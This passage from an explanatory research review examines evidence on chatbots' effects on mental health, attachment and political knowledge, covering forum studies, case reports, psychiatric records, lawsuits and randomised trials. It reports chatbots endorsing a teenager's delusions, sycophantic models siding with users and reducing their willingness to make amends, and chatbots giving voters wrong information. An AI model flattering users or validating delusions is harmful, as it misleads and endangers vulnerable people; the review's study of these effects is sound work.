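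The effects also seemed to depend on how companies made the change. When they removed or restricted something users relied on to maintain the relationship, the immediate change in the odds of suicidal expression was about 46% higher than after other disruptions. When they offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using an old model, the immediate change in the odds for loneliness was about 49% higher than when they did. With only 19 events, one unusual case could strongly influence these comparisons.

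The results may also exaggerate the usual reaction. Except for complete losses of access, the researchers included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction. The classifiers relied on words and short phrases, and the one for suicidal expression was trained on a forum for people in suicidal crisis. A user who wrote that a company had "killed" a companion might use similar words without being suicidal. Grief-related language also became more positive after changes that disrupted the relationship, which doesn't fit a simple increase in distress. Affectionate farewells may partly explain this.

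*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) searched more widely for harms that researchers might not think to ask about. A language model flagged 575,000 of 5.7 million Reddit posts as describing AI-related harm, and grief over discontinued AI companions emerged as a growing concern. In a check of 50 flagged posts, 35 had been flagged correctly. The paper reports that the model caught 97% of relevant posts, but this figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts. Unflagged posts were about nine times as common in the full collection, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to roughly 80%, though the sample was small enough to leave that estimate very uncertain. The method is useful for noticing new complaints early, but less useful for measuring how common they are.

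None of these forum studies can determine whether people are better off without the chatbot in the long run. Losing it could cause distress whether it was helping or harming them, just as people grieve for good friends and smokers feel awful when they give up cigarettes.

Researchers could use Character.AI's ban on younger users to study how losing access to a chatbot affects teenagers. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). Researchers could compare users just under 18 with those just over it, who should be similar apart from their access to these chats. Following both groups for several months would show whether the younger users slept better or saw more of their friends once any initial distress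 had passed. Teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another app would make any effect look smaller.

### Clinical case reports

A case report is a clinician's account of one patient. Unlike an anonymous post, it can include the results of a medical examination, the patient's history and sometimes their conversations with the AI system.

In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with hallucinations and delusions of grandeur. They had found thousands of chatbot messages dating back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. The match between the messages and her delusions is stronger evidence of a connection than chatbot use alone would be. But she had also gone a week without sleep and had a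 low-grade fever, which may also have affected her condition.

In other cases, illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already had a diagnosis of psychosis when he began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot could not have started his illness, though it might have slowed his recovery. Withdrawing from other people can also be a symptom of psychosis, so the illness may have led him to the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

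These reports show that a chatbot can endorse a delusion in a person who is becoming ill. They also give other doctors questions to ask: *Substance-induced manic psychosis* recommends asking patients which models they use, how often and for what purpose. The reports can't show how often chatbots contribute to psychosis, because doctors tend to publish unusual cases and don't report on patients who use chatbots and stay well. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence on "AI-associated psychosis" can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

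Coincidence alone would produce many such cases. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot every day, and that 30 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year whether or not they use one. (These numbers are invented.) Then

100,000,000 × 30 / 100,000 = 30,000

daily users would become psychotic each year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would probably talk to the chatbot about their delusions.

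To judge whether a drug caused a side effect, doctors often look at whether symptoms fade when the patient stops taking it and return when the patient starts again. This is harder to do with delusions that a chatbot may have caused. A patient in hospital may lose access to a phone and start antipsychotic medication on the same day, so doctors can't tell which helped. Giving the chatbot back to see whether the delusions return would be unethical.

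### Searching psychiatric records

Health records let researchers look for cases in a defined group of patients. A Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of 53,974 people who had used psychiatric services in one region between September 2022 and June 2025. The team looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The most common problems were delusions (11 cases), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five).

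The 38 patients are about 0.07% of those in the records, but this is not the rate of harm, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and would have missed many users. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard calling the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also attributes part of the increase in notes about such cases over time to greater awareness among staff.

The count could also overstate the harm. The researchers included cases in which a chatbot was the object of a delusion or a patient asked one about suicide methods, and some of these patients might have been just as ill without it. The true number would be 380 if clinicians recorded only one relevant case in ten, but chatbots would have contributed to only 19 of the 38 recorded cases if they made no difference to half of them. Which error is larger can't be determined from the records.

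The search also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness. Østergaard still argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia. Given this evidence, doctors can reasonably ask patients about their chatbot use and urge caution, even without proof that chatbots cause harm. Telling every patient to stop is harder to justify, because some might lose a source of help.

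A stronger study would ask every new patient the same questions about chatbot use. Researchers could then compare each patient's use in the weeks before a relapse with their use in earlier, healthier months. Dated conversation logs would help researchers establish whether heavy use began before the first symptoms, though early signs of psychosis are easy to miss.

Some press coverage has again claimed more than the research did. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* linked extensive chatbot use to severe outcomes such as self-harm, but the article's headline says chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm.

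### Lawsuits

Some families have sued chatbot companies. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. Character.AI has also faced lawsuits, and Do and colleagues link its ban on younger users to legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user.

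Courts can obtain records that most case reports lack, and each side can challenge the other's account. A complete log might show that a chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help, or that it repeatedly recommended a crisis line. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations and the messages it selected, which the court has not yet tested. Many civil cases settle, usually without resolving the question of cause.

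Even a verdict against a company would be of limited use to researchers. A civil court typically decides whether a product more likely than not contributed to harm in one case, and, like researchers, it can't observe what would have happened without the chatbot. The people who sue are also a small and unusual group, because they must have suffered a serious loss, found the conversations and persuaded a lawyer to take the case. Ten successful lawsuits would be strong grounds for changing how a chatbot responds to suicidal users, but they would not show how many people it had endangered.

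## Randomised trials with human participants

Randomised trials provide a fair comparison, which case reports and lawsuits lack. They assign participants to groups at random, so the groups should be alike on average at the start, even in characteristics nobody measured. But the results apply only to the conditions compared, and few trials have compared using a chatbot with not using one.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

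Between April and June 2025, Kirk and colleagues at AISI and Oxford ran a four-week trial of relationship-seeking behaviour in chatbots. They needed to set the chatbot's warmth precisely and prevent participants from changing it. Participants could have overridden written instructions by asking the chatbot to be friendlier, so the team used a steering vector, which alters the model's internal calculations.

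A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, then revises the numbers through a series of layers before producing a reply. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to the manner of the reply. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one of the layers:

steered numbers = original numbers + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking, a negative λ makes it colder and more formal, and the effect grows with the magnitude of λ.

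To find v, the team used thousands of pairs of replies, each with a warm and a cool reply to the same message. Training adjusted v until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cool reply more likely. The team trained 32 vectors on two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and chose one that changed warmth strongly while keeping the replies coherent. The chosen vector acts on layer 31 of the larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

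When simulated users asked the steered chatbot to change its manner, its relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points out of 10. But this check used doses of −1.5 and 1.5, stronger than any in the trial, so real participants may have had more success changing the manner of the milder versions.

The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. The model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. People with a warmer chatbot therefore probably had a more sycophantic one too, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy. The combination may be realistic, since Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to be warm also makes it more sycophantic.

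### Four weeks of conversations

The team randomly assigned each participant a dose, a subject and a memory setting.

| What varied | Conditions | People in each |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Five doses, from −1 to 1 | 394 to 402 |
| Subject | Emotional and personal matters | 997 |
| | UK policy debates | 999 |
| Memory | Chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations | 999 |
| | Chatbot treated each conversation as new | 997 |

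Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, choosing from a list of 25 topics. In the political conversations, the chatbot argued for a policy. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the trial. Similar shares of each group dropped out, which matters because the groups would no longer be comparable if, say, lonely people left one group but stayed in another.

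A second study gave 1,506 other people a single session of 30 to 40 minutes and questioned them again about a month later. The team randomised people within each study but not between the two studies.

Participants in the four-week trial rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was, from 0 to 100, after every conversation. Every Friday they answered questions about attachment. The main one measured separation distress by asking how strongly they agreed with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". At the start and end of the trial, they completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connections. The team combined the answers into scores for emotional health and social health.

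### Liking and attachment

The main analysis compared the average for the two warm doses with the average for the two cold ones.

| Outcome, from 0 to 100 | Difference in points (warm minus cold) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.47 |
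| Seeing the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.48 |

Few companies are choosing between a deliberately affectionate chatbot and a deliberately cold one, so most real design decisions, such as making an ordinary chatbot slightly warmer, would produce smaller differences than these.

The warm chatbots also became less appealing over time. In the first conversation, participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold chatbots. A developer that trains a model on people's ratings of single conversations could therefore overestimate how much they will enjoy its warmth a month later.

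Attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5. At a dose of 1 it was lower, and so were engagement and the tendency to see the AI as a friend. Kirk and colleagues suggest that very intense warmth puts people off, much as an almost human robot can seem creepy. They also say that the typical chatbot of 2025 is closest to the dose with the greatest impact. The margin is small, because the median model's 0.28 is almost midway between the unaltered model and the 0.5 dose, and the team tested nothing in between. The evidence that the strongest dose was not the most appealing is firmer than the evidence for where the peak lies.

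Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.61 points compared with political ones, a much larger effect than that of warmth. This is partly because of how reliance was measured. Participants reported whether they had used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice that week, and someone who has discussed their insomnia has more to act on than someone who has discussed rail policy. The memory setting made little difference to most outcomes, even though participants clearly noticed whether the chatbot remembered them.

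Most of the attachment measures are self-reports, so participants could have rated a friendly chatbot favourably out of politeness. Separation distress is only one of the four signs of attachment listed in an article from Harvard. Kirk and colleagues asked whether participants wanted to talk to the chatbot between sessions, but not whether it gave them a secure base for other parts of their lives.

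Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, mostly because of a jump in the final week. By then the question meant something different, because participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, along with their pay. These impending losses could explain much of the rise over time, but not the 6.04-point gap between warm and cold chatbots, since both groups faced the same ending. The rise was slightly steeper with warmer chatbots (p = 0.045). To test whether attachment builds up over time, researchers could randomly assign people to end their conversations after either two or four weeks.

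### Mood and well-being

People felt better after talking to a warm chatbot than to a cold one, by 2.89 points out of 100, but this advantage also shrank over the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health at the end. An earlier version of the paper gave 95% intervals that excluded effects much bigger than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, which is fairly strong evidence against a large average effect. Large benefits for some people and large harms for others could still cancel out in the average.

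Participants who spent the month discussing their feelings ended it with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations in the revised paper and 0.09 in the earlier version. With a gap of 0.06, a randomly chosen person from the politics group would score better than one from the feelings group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the subject made no difference.

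The team then used the single-session study to examine whether emotional conversations had harmed people or political ones had helped them. People who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than people who had only one session, by 0.16 standard deviations in the earlier version of the paper and 0.09 in the revised one. The interval printed beside the 0.09 appears to belong to the earlier estimate. People who discussed their feelings had about the same emotional health as those who had one session. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could have spent on something better for them.

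This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the comparison that the team did not randomise. The people who agreed to a month of daily tasks may have differed from those who agreed to one session, and the studies lost different shares of their participants. A month of paid, regular activity could also lift someone's mood whatever they discussed. The comparison between emotional and political topics does not have these problems, but it can't show whether discussing either topic with a chatbot was better than not using one.

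### The goodbye choice

At the end of both studies, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could finish immediately or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot. Their pay was fixed, so those who stayed spent extra time without earning more.

After a month, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% after a single session. The odds doubled, but the probability rose by only a little over half:

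43.9 / 28.0 ≈ 1.57

The increase is consistent with attachment growing with exposure. It could also reflect the difference between the two groups of volunteers, or ordinary courtesy, since people who might not say goodbye to a stranger after half an hour would do so after 20 meetings.

Averaged across doses, participants did not say goodbye significantly more often to relationship-seeking chatbots than to relationship-avoiding ones (p = 0.389). Goodbyes were most common at moderately warm doses but also fairly common at the coldest. The researchers suspect that people were curious how such a businesslike chatbot would respond. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at other doses.

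The choice between saying goodbye and leaving immediately appears to measure something related to attachment. People who said goodbye averaged 65.6 on separation distress, compared with 35.9 for those who left. But the questionnaires showed an average effect of warmth that the main behavioural test did not confirm, so the evidence for that effect still depends heavily on self-report.

### Wanting more and liking less

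Research on addiction distinguishes between liking something, the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, the drive to seek it out. A smoker, for example, can stop enjoying cigarettes but still crave them. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same pattern in individual participants. They estimated whether each person's ratings of the chatbot (liking) and separation distress (wanting) rose or fell over the month. They classed people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency.

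In the revised paper, 23.0% of participants had this profile. It was more common with relationship-seeking chatbots, and the team expressed the difference as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must be exposed for one more to show the pattern:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with warm chatbot − risk with cold chatbot)

The result was 23, which corresponds to a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. It was 11, or about 9 points, when people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot were compared with people who had political conversations with a cold one. An earlier version gave 20 and 12.

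The word "harm" overstates what was measured. The profile depends only on the direction of each change, so a person whose sadness rose from 30 to 31 while their liking fell from 80 to 79 could qualify. It is not a diagnosis, and a person can fit it without having used the chatbot too much or neglected anything. The problem with the final week also applies here, because the jump in separation distress at the end would push many people's wanting upwards.

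The 23% is unremarkable in itself. In the earlier version, which gave the full breakdown, wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 42.5%. If the two had moved independently, the expected share with both would have been

0.682 × 0.425 ≈ 0.29, or 29%

The team observed 23.4%, so liking and wanting tended to change together. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is more important because it is evidence that the chatbot's manner affected how many people had the profile.

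Warm chatbots also increased people's stated intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100. Gausen went further in her talk, saying that relationships with AI lead to "self reinforcement loops" and that people sought more companionship while enjoying it less. The trial did not measure whether people later sought more companionship. The evidence for a loop is that people with more separation distress also had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship, but this could mean that some people like it more than others. A survey six months later could test whether people assigned to warm chatbots went on to use AI companions more.

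### Two weeks without AI

Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to go without the chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day.

The people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Since 84.4% of participants said they used AI mostly for productivity, emotional conversations are unlikely to be the main explanation. Participants' comments suggest the change came from asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. If so, studies that look only at companionship could miss one way chatbots affect people's social lives.

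However, people knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and some may have expected to feel more sociable. The most dependent users may also have been unwilling to sign up. The effect on loneliness persisted two weeks after people went back to AI, and the estimate was larger (β = −0.16, p = 0.02), which is odd if current use was making them lonely. The effect might have lasted because people kept new habits or friendships, or because they believed the break had done them good.

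The result also doesn't prove that starting to use ChatGPT makes people lonelier by the same amount. Someone who has relied on AI for a year may react to losing it in ways that reveal little about how they would have lived if they had never used it.

### Following a chatbot's advice

Other researchers at AISI studied what people do after a single conversation with a chatbot (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). They recruited 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Each of these participants used one of eight versions of the chatbot, which differed in their safety instructions, how practical their advice was, and whether they had personal information about the user. A ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about hobbies.

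Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter reported following the chatbot's advice. GPT-4o also offered suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group reported following them. The 16-point difference therefore measures the effect of discussing personal problems better than the 75.6% does. Even that difference might include people who had already planned to see a doctor or update their CV before the chatbot advised it. Measuring how much the chatbot changed people's behaviour would require a group that thought about the same problem without it.

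Giving the chatbot personal information increased the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were no less likely to follow advice with serious consequences, and 62% of those who described their problem as very severe followed it. The researchers didn't assign people to problems of different severity, and relied on participants' own accounts of what they had done.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower on the team's combined well-being scale than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. People who followed advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was also true in the hobby group, perhaps because people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and start to feel better.

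Luettgau and colleagues also looked for individuals who got much worse. Around 6% to 8% of participants in each group moved above the clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, or deteriorated noticeably, with no detectable difference between groups. The trial could have missed a harmful effect, because only about one participant in nine was in the hobby group. If the true rate in that group was 7%, the rate among participants who discussed personal problems would have had to be nearly 12% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

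The conversations were also safer than ordinary ones. A separate model screened every reply and replaced any it judged harmful. Reviewers later found that 0.09% of replies might have been harmful, and that without the screening 22 people, just under 1% of the sample, would have seen at least one. Those figures come from single conversations, so the risk is probably higher for someone who talks to a chatbot every night.

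### The trial by OpenAI and MIT

The trial that accompanied OpenAI's study of its conversation logs shows how easily people can mistake a correlation for an effect of the randomised treatment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

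The revised paper reports no significant effects of these conditions on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this pattern does not establish a dose-response effect. As in the panel studies, a breakup during the trial could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to use the chatbot, and adjusting for participants' starting scores would not correct for this.

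A similar problem affects comparisons of text and voice that adjust for how long people used each one. If the expressive voice gets reluctant users to talk for longer, someone who uses it for 20 minutes a day may be quite different from someone who types for 20 minutes a day. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not the heavy users within them.

MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* says that the links with heavy use and personal characteristics are not causal. It also reports that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, but the revised paper does not support this as an overall effect.

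The trial by Fang and colleagues provides a check on one result from the ChatGPT logs, where voice conversations were several times as likely as text ones to contain emotional content. When people were randomly assigned to voice or text, the text conversations contained more emotional content and self-disclosure. People who want to talk about their feelings may choose to speak. Speaking itself may not make people more emotional, and could even make them more guarded, for example if others can overhear.

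Participants were less lonely on average by the end of the study, but everyone used the chatbot, so the team couldn't tell whether the chatbot had caused the change. Some of the change could be regression to the mean, the tendency of people who score unusually high or low at first to score closer to average later.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Other experiments have tested whether flattery affects how people treat one another. In a study published in *Science* in 2026, the Stanford computer scientist Myra Cheng and her colleagues first compared the answers of 11 models with those of people. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than people did. The prompts included general requests for advice and 2,000 prompts based on Reddit posts in which someone asked whether they were in the wrong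 and the consensus was that they were. The 49% is a relative difference, so if people had endorsed the user in 40% of cases (an invented figure), the models would have done so in about 60%.

After this model test, the team ran experiments with more than 2,400 people. Some participants discussed a dilemma adapted from Reddit, and others discussed a conflict from their own lives. The chatbot they talked to was either sycophantic or less inclined to agree. Those who talked to the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

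Participants rated the two kinds of chatbot as equally objective. This is worrying because users may not notice when a chatbot is flattering them. It also strengthens the experiment, because people who don't know they are talking to the flattering version are less likely to adjust their answers to suit the researchers.

An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found a possible explanation in an exploratory analysis. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. A further experiment could test this by keeping the chatbot's agreement the same and varying only how much it discussed the other person.

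The word "dependence" in that title refers to people saying that they would return, which is far weaker than emotional reliance. The researchers measured willingness to make amends just after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. Greater willingness is not always better, because some participants may have been right not to apologise in the conflicts from their own lives. The researchers heard only one side of those conflicts, whereas there was broad agreement about who was at fault in the Reddit dilemmas.

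### Trials that found benefits

Several trials have found that talking to a chatbot makes people feel better, at least for a short time. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) found that an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. Feeling heard appeared to explain much of the effect. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to AI increased happiness.

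*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews evidence that AI companions reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based AI assistant, with some relief over periods of about a week. It also cites a six-week study in which college students given a wellness companion had better emotional and general well-being than students not assigned the app. The students without the app had no substitute activity, so some of the benefit may have come from expecting to feel better or from setting aside time each day to reflect.

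SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, nearly 300 first-year students texted another new student, chatted daily with a very supportive AI companion, or, in the comparison group, wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became measurably less lonely.

The human partners had an advantage over the chatbot because, as De Freitas's review notes, these students had met briefly in person beforehand. The review also notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. With about 100 people in each group, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed a smaller benefit from the companion. The result is stronger evidence for introducing lonely students to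 each other than for concluding that chatbots don't help.

The four-week trial is compatible with short-term benefits, since warm chatbots lifted people's mood after a conversation but not their well-being after a month. Whether brief comfort is worthwhile depends partly on what the person would have done instead, such as ringing a friend or watching YouTube.

### People and situations that trials miss

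Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, so their results may not apply to a 14-year-old who uses a Character.AI companion. Researchers have good reason not to assign children to a chatbot designed to make them attached to it. They could more easily justify a trial that makes a chatbot less relationship-seeking for teenagers who already use it, or one that helps some families limit its use.

People in crisis are also largely missing. Luettgau and colleagues deliberately studied single, structured conversations in the general population for ethical and safety reasons. In the four-week trial, participants could press a button to report harm, and they used it only for technical problems. That is reassuring about common harms but not about rare ones. When nobody in a sample experiences a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the sample size:

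3 / 1,996 ≈ 0.15%, or 1 person in 665

OpenAI's estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania among ChatGPT users in a given week was about half that rate. A trial to study such cases would need many more participants, and researchers would have to intervene when someone became ill, which would change the outcome they were trying to measure.

Four weeks is also a short time to study people's relationships with chatbots. Over several years, reliance could grow, or people could lose interest, as some participants began to do with the warm chatbots. Longer trials are harder to run because more people drop out and the models go out of date. By the end of a three-year trial, few people outside it might still be using the chatbot it tested. Researchers could instead keep following participants after a short trial to see whether using a warm or cold chatbot has lasting effects.

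Trials also tend to measure effects on users but not on the people around them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The social effects of AI interaction* describes a project that uses a randomised trial to study whether prolonged use of language models changes how people perceive one another. If it does, users' friends and colleagues could be affected even if they never use a chatbot.

Free choice is the hardest condition to reproduce. Participants in the four-week trial were paid to talk for a set time to a chatbot they had not chosen. People who pick a companion themselves, name it and talk to it late into the night may become far more attached. Most participants might never have sought such a relationship, so the average effect could also hide a larger effect on those who would.

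Researchers can get closer to ordinary use by randomly encouraging people to use a chatbot without requiring it. Suppose that they offer half of a group a free subscription to a companion app, and that 60% of those offered it use the app, compared with 20% of the rest. If the group with the offer ends up 0.10 points lonelier on average (all these numbers are invented), the estimated effect on people who used the app because of the offer is

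0.10 / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.25 points

The calculation assumes that the offer affects loneliness only by getting people to use the app, and that it doesn't discourage anyone from using it. It also leaves out people who would have used the app anyway, who are probably the most attached. To study them, researchers would have to vary the chatbot itself, which only the company that runs it can easily do. Companies already test different versions of their products on different users, and could test warmth in the same way, with users' consent and with independent researchers measuring the effects on them.

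## Political information: a second effect measured several ways

Researchers have also used surveys, logs, model tests and trials to study how chatbots affect people's political knowledge and opinions. Knowledge is easier to study than emotional reliance in one respect, because researchers can check whether a belief is true.

### How many voters asked a chatbot

In the four days after the UK general election of 4 July 2024, AISI surveyed 2,499 adults who were eligible to vote. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, reported that 32% of chatbot users had asked one about current affairs or political issues. Only 1,024 of the respondents used chatbots, so the share of all eligible voters is

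1,024 / 2,499 × 32% ≈ 41% × 32% ≈ 13%

The paper's abstract gives the period as the week before the election, but the questionnaire asked about the previous four weeks. The question also covered political issues in general, so someone who had asked ChatGPT about the war in Ukraine would count even if the answer was irrelevant to their vote.

In a separate question in the same survey, respondents chose which sources they had used to find out about politics over those four weeks. Only 9% chose AI chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search. People may forget a passing question to a chatbot when asked where they get their news, but remember it when asked what they use chatbots for. AISI recruited respondents online, which could make both estimates of chatbot use too high.

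Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15% of 1,892 registered US voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Many more probably read AI-written summaries at the top of their search results. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) therefore refers to the small share of voters who "knowingly" turn to chatbots for this purpose.

Reports can confuse a share of chatbot users with a share of all adults. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about four in 10 US adults used chatbots to search for information. A photo caption in McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), gives the figure as 42% of chatbot users, which would be only about a fifth of adults.

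Logs also show when people ask AI about politics. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic data cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). On Election Day in November, the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. They were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and ballot measures, which get less publicity. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that information-seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' political messages in several collections of conversations.

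### Chatbots compared with internet search

Luettgau and colleagues ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK to test whether chatbots leave people better or worse informed. In the first trial, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of these topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. The changes in their ratings on the other two topics showed how much their answers would have changed without the research.

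People gained knowledge with both chatbots and search. Compared with the other topics, belief in true statements rose relative to belief in false ones by an average of 0.26 on the scale of the team's statistical model. The gain from chatbots was only 0.02 larger than the gain from search. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search users.

The evidence that the two methods are equally good is weaker than it appears from these averages. The team had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible. Establishing equivalence would require the whole 95% interval for the difference to fall within that range, but it ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The results are compatible with chatbots teaching people anywhere from about a third less than search does to about 50% more. They are still good evidence that these chatbots did not leave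 people less informed than before.

Some statements were also hard to classify. The team marked as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, although some researchers have argued this. Such mistakes affect both groups, so they make the test a poorer measure of knowledge without clearly favouring either method.

In the second trial, with 1,711 people, the team told GPT-4o either to flatter users' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Users learned roughly as much as they did from GPT-4o without these instructions. But the team also told the persuasive version to use only accurate information and logical arguments, and a version that argued dishonestly might have done more damage.

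The survey estimates how many voters consult chatbots, and the trials estimate what a short research session does to their knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* (September 2025) summarizes the work and concludes that concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That conclusion is reasonable for average knowledge of long-running issues, but it is less well supported for voters who ask their own leading questions or ask about very recent changes.

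### Studies that found more misinformation

Another randomised study, *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, found worse results for AI. It compared GPT-4o with Google News among people in India and elsewhere. GPT-4o users reported learning more, but they were worse at telling misinformation from fact, especially when they used it as a chatbot. The choice of comparison may partly explain why this result conflicts with AISI's, because Google News draws on news outlets while a general search can return any kind of website. A model's out-of-date information is also a bigger problem for current news than for the policy facts that AISI tested.

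The study is also a reason for caution about one of AISI's survey results. Of the people who had used chatbots for political information, 87% thought the answers were accurate, but people may feel well informed when they are not.

Several model tests before the 2026 US midterms found frequent errors. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises McQue's report on a study that put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of AI-generated voter guides. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* reports on a benchmark from Forum AI, a company that the article's author works for as an expert. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites tests by NewsGuard, which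 monitors false claims in the news.

| Described by | What the testers examined | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
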